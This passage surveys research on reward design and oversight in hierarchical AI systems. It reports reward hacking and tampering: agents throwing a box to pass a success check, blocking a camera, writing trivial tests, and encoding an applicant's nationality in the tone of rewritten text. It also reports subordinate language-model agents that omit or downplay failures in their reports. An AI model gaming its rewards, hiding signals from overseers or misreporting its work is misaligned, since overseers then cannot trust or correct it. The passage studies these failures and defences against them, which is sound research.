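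A language model that plans from notes about earlier attempts can make the same mistake without any training of its own. A note that the robot can't open doors may predate the robot's last training run. Recording the robot's version with each result shows which notes need retesting.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The subordinate described so far takes its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the reward's author wanted, given the environment the author had in mind.

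"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The reward's designer wants the robot to move quickly and stay off the grass, and tests the reward only on maps with those two kinds of ground. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it may walk straight through the lava.

Inverse reward design starts by assuming that authors tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. For each possible true reward, the probability that the author would write the observed reward is proportional to

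exp(β × V_train)

where V_train is the true reward earned in training by an agent that follows the written one, and β, unrelated to the earlier β, is how competent the agent assumes the author to be. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. The training maps have no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it fit the evidence equally well. The robot's opinion about lava stays wherever it started.

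The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point per step. A route through two squares of lava takes 5 steps, and a route around takes 9. The robot gives a 10% probability to losing another 10 points on each lava square. The route through lava loses 5 points if lava is harmless and 25 if it isn't, for an average of 7. That is less than the 9 points lost by going around, so a robot that minimises its average loss will still walk through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot consider a sample of plausible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. In the worst case, the route through lava loses 25 points and the route around loses 9, so the robot goes around.

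In the grid-world experiments, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed about the ground in training but disagreed about lava, which created a loophole in the reward. The robot dealt with this by going to a target that both sensors recognised. Avoiding lava was harder when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

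A narrow subordinate agent would need several things that it usually lacks:

- a description of the environment for which the planner wrote the reward;
- a range of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one;
- a model of how the planner chooses and tests rewards, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also lists among the method's assumptions;
- enough computing power to plan under many possible rewards.

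An ordinary trained policy doesn't reason about its author's wishes or search for plans, and it doesn't consult a reward once training is over. Adding those abilities would make the agent considerably less narrow, though some networks might learn to search without being designed to. A separate program could do the reasoning before training and give the agent a more cautious reward, but the simulator would then have to include the unfamiliar situations.

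The method also depends on the planner having written a reward that works in training. It can help with lava, which the reward's author never saw, but not with the agent that stays at the intermediate goal, because that behaviour already appears in training. Inverse reward design assumes that the author chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour in training, so the agent would infer that staying is probably intended. If an automatic search selected the reward, the agent would learn mostly about the search's measure of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask the author follow-up questions about cases where plausible rewards disagree. In a two-level system, those questions would go to the planner, which may not be able to answer them.

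## Reporting results back to the planner

Suppose two agents each solve the DoorKey puzzle in 5% of episodes. The first gets 0.02 points for every step forward, so it walks in circles. It earns 4 points in 200 steps, while reaching the goal is worth only 1. The second gets 0.001 points for picking up the key and nothing more until the goal, so it has hardly any reason to pick it up. The planner should cut the first agent's bonus for walking and raise the second agent's bonus for the key. If the report contains only the success rate, the planner can't tell which change each agent needs, and raising the bonus for walking would make the first agent worse.

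*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the agent that walks in circles, found while testing rewards written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's system adds the average reward to the report and applies two rules after a short training run. If the average reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, it warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it warns that the bonuses may be too small. The language model then rewrites the reward.

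Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the report on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, another puzzle with a key and a locked door. These are the success rates after revision:

| Puzzle | Success rate and average reward | Same, plus a list of common mistakes | Same, plus a specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 by 8) | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |

The warnings follow from the two numbers, so they add no information about the agent. The language model had both numbers in every version but often revised badly without help in interpreting them. Most of the improvement came from the list, and the difference between the last two columns may be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues also gave the list to a model that wrote the reward only once, revision had no clear advantage with any of three language models.

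A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the warning about unearned bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues think false warnings had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

Both rules apply only when success is low, and the system stops revising once success is high enough. But a robot can succeed every time by throwing a package it was supposed to push.

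### The Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the numerical feedback Ma and colleagues used in Eureka has this weakness. Policies that fail in different ways can have similar numbers, which don't tell the planner what to fix. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a report based on recordings:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at a picture of the scene, and lists the subtasks.
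2. It writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of parts that range from 0 to 1.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward function and records three episodes of each policy.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from each recording, along with the reward values at each step. For every subtask, it describes what the robot did and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a reason.
5. The system keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then writes new reward functions that try to correct the faults it found.

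Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 short tabletop tasks with a robot arm and four longer humanoid tasks. Each search had five rounds, with four reward functions per round for the tabletop tasks and eight for the humanoid tasks. They ran Eureka with the same language model, instructions and training budget. A different model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the final policies followed the instruction. The benchmarks' own tests measured success.

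| Tasks | Reward from | Instruction-following | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tabletop | Benchmark designers | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Benchmark designers | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that numerical feedback is usually enough for short tasks. The exception was plugging in a charger, which only RDA solved. In one recording, the robot carried the charger to the socket and hovered there, because the reward for getting closer had almost levelled off. GPT-5 added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. It goes from at most 0.37 at 1 centimetre from the goal to 0.61 at half a centimetre, where the charger counts as inserted.

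### From leaning on a box to pushing it with both hands

In the package task, the humanoid was instructed to walk to a box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to a target. The benchmark's success test checks only whether the box is within 10 centimetres of the target. Eureka's humanoid passed by throwing the box. Early in the search, RDA's humanoid also reached a success rate of 1.0, but it leaned on the box with its torso, and its score for instruction-following was only 0.30. Because the success rate was already at its maximum, it gave the planner no reason to revise the reward.

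Lee and colleagues publish the details of one revision. In the recording, the robot crouches, leans against the back of the box and pushes it close to the target, but the episode never passes the success test. GPT-5 gave full marks for getting behind the box and facing the right way, and half marks for the other five subtasks. It noted that the reward for hand contact was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, and concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands.

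GPT-5 then reworded the subtask for hand placement to require both palms to stay flat against the box, and revised the code. Simplified, the main change was this:

```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward_reward = forward_reward * both_hands
progress_reward = progress_reward * both_hands
```

Each contact score ranges from 0 to 1. If the left hand scores 0.5 and the right hand 0, their average is 0.25 but the minimum is 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the box. GPT-5 also gave hand contact more weight and forward speed less. Over the whole search, instruction-following on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

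The new condition still has a loophole, which Lee and colleagues don't discuss. The contact score measures how close each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face. A hand 10 centimetres away scores about 0.6, so a robot that pushes with its chest while both hands hover at that distance would keep about 60% of the reward for moving the box. The log would show fairly good hand contact, and someone would have to watch the recording to notice the problem.

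### How strong the evidence is

Lee and colleagues added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time and tested each version on the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Instruction-following | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses recordings | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also divides the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

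Analysing the recordings accounts for most of the gain. But RDA uses the analysis both to select the best reward function and to explain what needs fixing, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two uses. Better selection alone might account for some of the improvement, because Eureka's success score can't rank pushing above throwing.

The scores for instruction-following also come from an AI model. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias, but both are OpenAI models that judge from images, and they may make some of the same mistakes. RDA's search favours policies that GPT-5 rates highly, so it would also favour any that both models wrongly rate highly. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded.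 Lee and colleagues don't report human ratings, which would be the obvious way to check the judge's scores.

The reported scores also don't match the stated scale. Lee and colleagues say they divided the 1-to-5 ratings by 5, which would make the lowest possible score 0.2, but they report 0.08 for the designers' reward on the package task. If they instead rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, the final policy's score of 0.68 means an average rating of 3.7, not 3.4. Either way, its average rating was between "partially correct" and "mostly correct" on GPT-4.1's scale.

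Each task had 60 ratings, but these came from only three searches with different random seeds. Asking GPT-4.1 about the same video four times reduces noise in the ratings but doesn't show how much results would vary between searches. The humanoid averages come from 12 searches across four tasks, so the large difference in instruction-following is more convincing than the small difference in success.

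RDA also had trouble when the reward for an early subtask conflicted with a later one. In the basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket, but the reward for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw. The agent that stayed at the intermediate goal had a similar problem. An accurate report can identify the conflict, but the planner still needs a way to write a reward that changes once the humanoid has caught the ball. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask is active.

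### When the visual report is wrong

An agent trained directly on a visual judge's scores is much more likely to exploit the judge's mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that learned to get high scores from a vision-language model without ever completing its assembly task. Testing whether the assembly was complete would expose that problem immediately.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a visual reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but episodes in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, a fault that a success test can miss. When they trained the robot on the simulator's own success test, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

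Robometer had seemed accurate before training because it scored a random successful episode above a random failed one about 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress. When the failed episode involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

A simple model of training shows why both outcomes became more common. It multiplies the share of each outcome by exp(score/β) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If every episode has the average score for its outcome and β is 0.5, the result is:

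| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

In the experiment, the right drawer reached 27% and the wrong drawer 25%. Under weak optimisation, any outcome that scores above the overall average, which was 0.32 here, becomes more common, even if successes score higher.

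Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that can be run before training. Someone labels episodes from the untrained policy, scores them with the reward model, and compares the average score for wrong-object failures with the average for the outcomes they could replace. The check correctly predicted whether these failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, while a single training run has 5,040 episodes.

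They also found a fix that works in simulators. After each episode, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, re-renders the scene and scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then looks the same as doing nothing. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. On a real robot, 24.2% of trials ended in wrong-drawer failures after ordinary Robometer training, compared with 10.8% after training with the fixed reward.

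### What written reports leave out

A language model subordinate often reports in words, and its report can also omit the fact that the planner needs. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a planner that asked another model to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated visitors blocked access to the page, but the subordinate didn't report this, so the planner kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing subordinates to report such failures helped only a little.

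A report can also mention a problem but make it sound unimportant. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent finds that a document lacks the security approval required to send it outside the company. The summary for the next agent describes the approval as a formality, and that agent tries to send the document. Checking that the report covers every topic wouldn't catch this, because the summary does mention the approval. A separate field reading "approved: no" would be harder to soften.

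The loss grows when agents summarise earlier summaries. If each summary keeps 90% of the important facts in its source, only 59% (0.9⁵) remain after five summaries in a row. If each agent instead writes its summary from the original record, the fifth still has about 90%. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six language models and found that summarising summaries caused most of the loss. Writing each summary from the record removed that loss, but someone has to store the whole record and each agent has to reread it.

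### Reports that the subordinate can influence

In the cases described so far, the subordinate has benefited from errors in the report without changing how the report is made. Some agents can also tamper with the reporting. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its own camera so that the room appears clean.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. Under standard feedback, an agent learns the reward for a state only while it is in that state. In one example, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, and it never receives evidence that the shower is a bad place to be. In a small grid world with one faulty square, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 per step, but its true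 average was 0.01.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, a person in the kitchen can tell the robot whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that its feedback is wrong in at most one of them.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards for states 1 and 2 |
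|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | State 1 has reward 0 | State 2 has reward 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | Rewards are 0 and 1 | Rewards are 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

With standard feedback, either observation could be the wrong one, so the agent can rule out only rewards of 1 and 0. With decoupled feedback, the feedback about both rewards is the same in both states. It must be correct, because otherwise it would be wrong in both states, which the agent knows is impossible.

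Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state that it knows to be safe. Otherwise, if up to q states may give false feedback, it needs to observe each reward from more than 2q states. With two faulty states, observations from five states are enough, because at least three of them give the correct reward. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and that the non-faulty states always report correctly.

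For a planner, this means checking a subtask through a source of evidence that the subordinate's situation doesn't affect. A camera in the hallway could show whether the room is clean even if the robot has covered its own camera. But a second camera wouldn't help with the drawers, because Robometer confuses the drawers with each other. If every observer makes that mistake, a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

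### Feedback on actions that the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed a form of decoupled feedback for neural networks. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. The rating should reflect the action's long-term effects, so the agent learns to maximise the next rating instead of a total over time.

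Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. It chooses each action half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the agent carries out, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the agent learns to press the button. If the supervisor instead rates an action chosen independently of the one carried out, the button adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, which preserves the deserved difference of 1, so the agent learns to work.

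Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
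| Ratings of an independently chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard rewards that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using ratings that already account for long-term effects, which removes the benefit of setting up a chance to tamper later. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that gained nothing by tampering. The penalty failed even though the detector had worked well on a previously unseen agent. The trained agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

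The guarantee fails if an action raises only its own rating. In the example, the button affects the ratings for pressing and working equally. If it instead convinced the supervisor that pressing buttons is good, the rating for pressing would rise more. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

### What each kind of report costs

Reporting the success rate and the totals for each part of the reward takes almost no extra work once the training code records them. Watching behaviour takes more. In a humanoid search, RDA trains 40 policies and records 120 episodes, so GPT-5 has to make 840 judgments for a task with seven subtasks. The whole search takes 240 to 360 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 20 to 40 for a tabletop task. Eureka's searches had the same training budget but didn't need the visual judgments.

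Decoupled feedback needs either extra observations from places the agent can't corrupt or a supervisor who can judge actions that never happened. Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for about 100 million steps, using ratings from a program that had access to the true rewards. People couldn't provide ratings for that many steps. They might find it easier to rate high-level choices, such as sending a robot to a particular place, than individual motor commands.

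A planner could save money by watching only the policy with the highest success rate in each round. For a humanoid task, that would mean 15 recordings instead of 120. But the planner might then discard the robot that pushes the package in favour of one that throws it.

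## Supervising both levels with limited human attention

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a person can reliably judge only about 10 at a time. The person can rate five 10-step subtasks separately, but good ratings on all of them don't guarantee a good result, as the robot that left by the wrong door showed. Some researchers propose giving the person AI assistants to help judge. Others have worked out when ratings of short pieces are enough to train the whole system.

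### Agents that help people judge other agents

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a person rates an agent's behaviour. A model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions, so the person doesn't have to rate every attempt. This works only if the person can tell good work from bad. For tasks that are too hard for a person to judge alone, the paper proposes recursive reward modelling. A person trains agent A₁ on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of A₂, which learns a harder task, and so on.

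Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are narrower than writing a novel and easier for people to judge, but together they have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant looks at the ending, the writing agent may learn to write any ending that helps its other ratings. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of jobs and another could look for omissions.

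The alignment researcher Paul Christiano outlined a related scheme in 2017. A trusted but slow overseer, such as a human expert, supplies the rewards for training an agent that is weaker than the expert but much faster. The expert then works with many copies of the agent, perhaps consulting them thousands of times in an hour, and this team becomes the overseer for a stronger agent.

The scheme is affordable only if training rarely requires consulting the overseeing team. Suppose the team costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent it trains. Consulting the team once every 10,000 runs of the agent then adds 10% to the cost, while consulting it once every 100 runs costs ten times as much as running the agent.

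Errors could also build up from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether a narrow agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether the process could dampen them. Christiano warned that the probability of failure might grow exponentially. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which each trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of three steps succeeds 51% of the time and a chain of six only 26%.

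### Rating ten steps of a fifty-step task

Errors don't have to multiply when a person rates every subordinate directly. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a planner that makes H_h decisions, each of which gives a subordinate H_l steps to reach a goal. The person can judge a sequence as long as H_h or H_l, whichever is larger. With 5 subtasks of 10 steps each, the person can judge one subtask or the five-item plan, but not all 50 steps together.

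The running example is a persuasive essay. The state is the text so far, and the planner chooses an instruction such as "add an argument using X". A goal function turns the text and the instruction into a goal state, which is the same text with that argument included. The subordinate then has a limited number of words to reach that state. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point for qualities such as clear structure, and the value of the essay is the total.

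In the first version of the problem, the person numerically rates the steps within each subtask but never rates the plan. Yan and Lipton assume that somebody has supplied the goal function and that every goal has a policy that reaches it with certainty. They measure regret against the best system that always reaches its goals.

### A bonus for the right exit state

A subordinate trained only on its own ratings can leave the next subordinate unable to earn any points. Suppose an essay is divided into five subtasks. In the first, one policy earns 9 points by writing a vivid argument that contradicts the thesis, and nothing after that can earn points. Another policy earns 6 points and reaches the subtask's goal, and if all five subtasks go this way, the essay earns 30. The subordinate's own ratings favour the first policy, even though the essay then earns only 9.

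Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus, κ, for ending in the goal state:

subtask reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_{H_l} + κ × (1 if the exit state is the goal, otherwise 0)

κ = max(C, 2 × H_h × H_l)

For 5 subtasks of 10 steps, 2 × H_h × H_l is 100. If C is no larger than that, κ is 100:

| First subtask | Points earned | Score without κ | Score with κ | Total for the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a dead end | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
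| Reaches the goal | 6 | 6 | 106 | 30 |

Any bonus above 3 would have been enough here, but κ is much larger because it is set for the worst case. The whole task is worth at most 50 points, so missing a goal can lose up to 50 points of later reward. It can also make the planner's estimate of that later reward wrong by up to 50, and κ has to cover both.

The constant C is meant to handle policies that nearly always reach the goal. A policy that earns 9 points and reaches the goal 98% of the time scores 9 + 98 = 107, which still beats the reliable policy's 106. The reliable policy wins only if C, and therefore κ, is larger than 150.

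A bonus this large makes subordinates very cautious. Suppose the policy that earns 9 points leads to a dead end only 5% of the time. With κ at 100, it scores 104, below the 106 scored by the policy that earns 6. But if the other four subordinates earned 6 points each, using the 9-point policy for the first subtask would give an average total of 9 + 0.95 × 24, or 31.8, which is better than 30. The theory doesn't count this difference as regret, because its benchmark includes only policies that always reach their goals.

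### Why the losses add up instead of multiplying

Yan and Lipton's planner starts with an optimistic estimate of how many points each subtask could earn. It tries the most promising subtasks and revises the estimates as ratings come in. Each estimate is the average rating so far, plus an allowance for how much the subordinate may still improve, minus κ times the share of attempts that missed the goal. The allowance is large enough to offset the penalty for misses that more training will remove.

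When the planner predicts what will follow a subtask, it assumes that the subordinate reaches its goal, much as the planner in Hierarchical Actor-Critic does. Its predictions therefore stay fixed while the subordinates change.

The proof depends on how κ enters a subordinate's regret:

regret in one subtask = points lost within the subtask + κ × number of missed goals

A missed goal can harm the rest of the task by at most 2 × H_h × H_l points, and κ is at least that large. The regret of the subordinate that missed the goal therefore already includes all the damage to later subtasks, and nothing is left to compound. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the regret of the whole system is at most

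the sum over subtasks of [R(N) + H_h × H_l × √N]

where N is the number of times the system attempts a subtask, and R(N) is an upper limit on the subordinate's regret over those attempts.

Suppose a subordinate loses 1 point on each of 40 early attempts and 100 points on each of three others where it misses its goal. Its regret is 40 + 300, or 340 points. If all five subordinates do the same, their total regret is 1,700. The formula's √N term comes to 25,000 points over 10,000 episodes, an average of 2.5 per episode. Over 40,000 episodes, the average is 1.25. With a standard learning algorithm, R(N) also grows in proportion to √N, so four times as much training halves the average loss.

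This answers the question that Leike and colleagues left open, but only for systems in which the person rates each subordinate directly. The result doesn't cover a chain in which one AI judges the next. It also limits how much the person has to judge at once, but not the total. Over 10,000 episodes, the person would rate 50,000 pieces, which together contain every step the agents took. A reward model trained on a sample of the ratings would save most of this work, but the theorem doesn't account for the model's errors.

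### Totals and thumbs-up ratings

Yan and Lipton's method uses a rating for every step, which takes a lot of human attention. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into m equal segments, gives the agent only one rating per segment, and compares two kinds of rating.

If each rating is the segment's total reward plus some random error, the best achievable regret is about the same whether the agent receives one rating for the whole episode or one for every step. A person could therefore give each subtask a single score without slowing learning much. The result assumes that the ratings are right on average even for long segments, which a person with limited attention may not manage.

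With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the length of the segments matters a great deal. In Du and colleagues' model, a segment with total reward x gets a thumbs-up with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose one policy earns 10 points in an episode and another earns 9. If a person rates whole episodes, the policies get a thumbs-up 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, so their ratings almost never differ. If the person instead rates five equal segments of each episode, worth 2 points each under the first policy and 1.8 under the second, the figures are 88.1% and 85.8%, a large enough difference for the agent to learn from.

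The limit on regret contains the factor exp(H × r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest reward for one step, and m is the number of segments. If H × r_max is 10, the factor is 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five. Another factor, √m, offsets a little of this reduction. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended these results to worlds with too many states to list, where the reward depends on known features of each state and action. They also let the algorithm choose where each segment ends, and found that segments of equal length gave the best guarantee. That seems to count against dividing the ratings by subtask, but the theory assumes that segments of the same length are equally easy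 to judge. A person may find a complete argument much easier to rate than a segment containing the second half of one argument and the first half of the next.

### Why comparisons within subtasks can't rank the subtasks

People often find it easier to say which of two pieces is better than to score either one. In the second version of Yan and Lipton's problem, the person only makes comparisons, and subtask ratings may no longer be enough.

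Suppose the planner has to choose between subtasks A and B. The subordinates have two policies for each, and the person prefers A1 to A2 and B1 to B2. The returns could be either of these:

| A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Better subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | B |

In Yan and Lipton's model, the probability that a person prefers one piece to another depends only on the difference between their returns. That difference is 1 point in every comparison here, so whichever row is true, the person prefers A1 to A2, and B1 to B2, about 73% of the time. More of these comparisons therefore can't show the planner which row is true. If it chooses A and the second row is true, it loses 6 points every time. Yan and Lipton prove that for any planner that learns by a deterministic rule, there is a problem of this kind where its loss never shrinks, however many comparisons within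 subtasks it receives.

The exception is when the same qualities matter in every subtask. If an argument's value depends only on its clarity and evidence, and both vary among the drafts of each argument, then comparing drafts shows how much each quality is worth. The planner can use those weights to compare different arguments. This fails if the value also depends on something that never varies within a subtask, such as the argument's topic. All drafts on the same topic share that part of the value, so it cancels out when they are compared.

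When comparisons within subtasks aren't enough, people also have to compare plans. A person can easily read a five-item plan, but can't tell from the plan alone how well the subordinate agents will carry it out.

### Judging a plan as intended or as carried out

Suppose an essay with perfectly written arguments would earn 40 points if it followed a bold outline and 30 if it followed a safer one. The current subordinates would earn 20 points with the bold outline and 28 with the safer one. A person would choose the bold outline if they imagined perfect writing, but the safer one if they knew the subordinates' limits.

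Yan and Lipton analysed both ways of judging. Here N_l is the number of comparisons within subtasks and N_h is the number of comparisons between plans:

| What the person judges | How the error shrinks | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, assuming perfect execution | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) | What each completed subtask would ideally look like |
| Plans, given the current subordinates | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) | How well each subordinate performs now |
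| Subtasks only, when that is enough | N_l^(−1/2) | Nothing about the plan |

To cut the N_l part of the error to a tenth, a system needs 100 times as many subtask comparisons if the person judges plans by how they are actually carried out, and 10,000 times as many if the person assumes perfect execution. The second rate is slower because the person judges an ideal essay while the system learns from what its subordinates write. This mismatch shrinks as the subordinates improve, but it affects every comparison between plans, so collecting many of them while the subordinates are still poor adds a lot of misleading data.

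Judging plans by how they are carried out is much harder for the person, who has to learn about the subordinates and update that knowledge whenever they change. Yan and Lipton suggest that an AI assistant could supply the information, but its summary may hide the faults that matter.

The rates are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a budget. The analysis assumes that instructions can make people value reaching the goal at least as much as κ requires. With a bonus of 100 points, the success wins almost every comparison with a miss, so these comparisons reveal little about anything else. The constants in the proof grow exponentially with the size of such weights, much as they do for thumbs-up ratings of long segments.

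### The danger of judging by results

The faster rate favours judging what the subordinates actually do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about how the judge learns what they do.

Their method, MONA, trains an agent to maximise only its next rating, as Uesato and colleagues did. The rating includes the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later, but can't depend on what actually happens later. The agent therefore has no incentive to take a step that helps it only through a trick the overseer didn't foresee.

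In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, much as a planner might write a specification for its subordinate. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps taught the first model to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained using MONA with the same ratings, the model scored lower on its own tests but better on a hidden set.

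In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewriting. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when another model rated the rewriting directly. When the rating instead depended on the answer a fixed decision-maker gave after reading the text, the hidden signals returned.

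A planner could exploit its judge in the same way. If the judge learns how well a plan works by running the subordinates and reading the final score, the planner can gain from plans that exploit faults in that score. This danger can't show up in Yan and Lipton's theory, which treats people's ratings as evidence of the true reward. Their subordinates are already short-sighted in roughly the way MONA requires, since each one's score ends with its own subtask and κ, but their planner maximises the total over the whole task.

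An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't recognise its value in advance. MONA also doesn't stop tricks that fit within a single step, such as writing code that checks for the expected inputs and returns memorised answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately.

The overseer's predictions don't have to be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent is meant to push just one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two boxes for twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues found that even very noisy predictions could produce the intended behaviour if the agent optimised over a few more steps.

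They calculated those predictions from a policy that already did the task properly, then added noise. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced them with the output of a model that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect predictions | 0% | 99.9% |
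| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath thinks too little training explains most of its failures. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has had little chance to learn how to cheat.

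### Goals that subordinates can't reach

Real subordinates can rarely reach a goal with certainty. A robot's wheels slip, and a website that a software agent needs may be down. Yan and Lipton's guarantee doesn't cover these cases.

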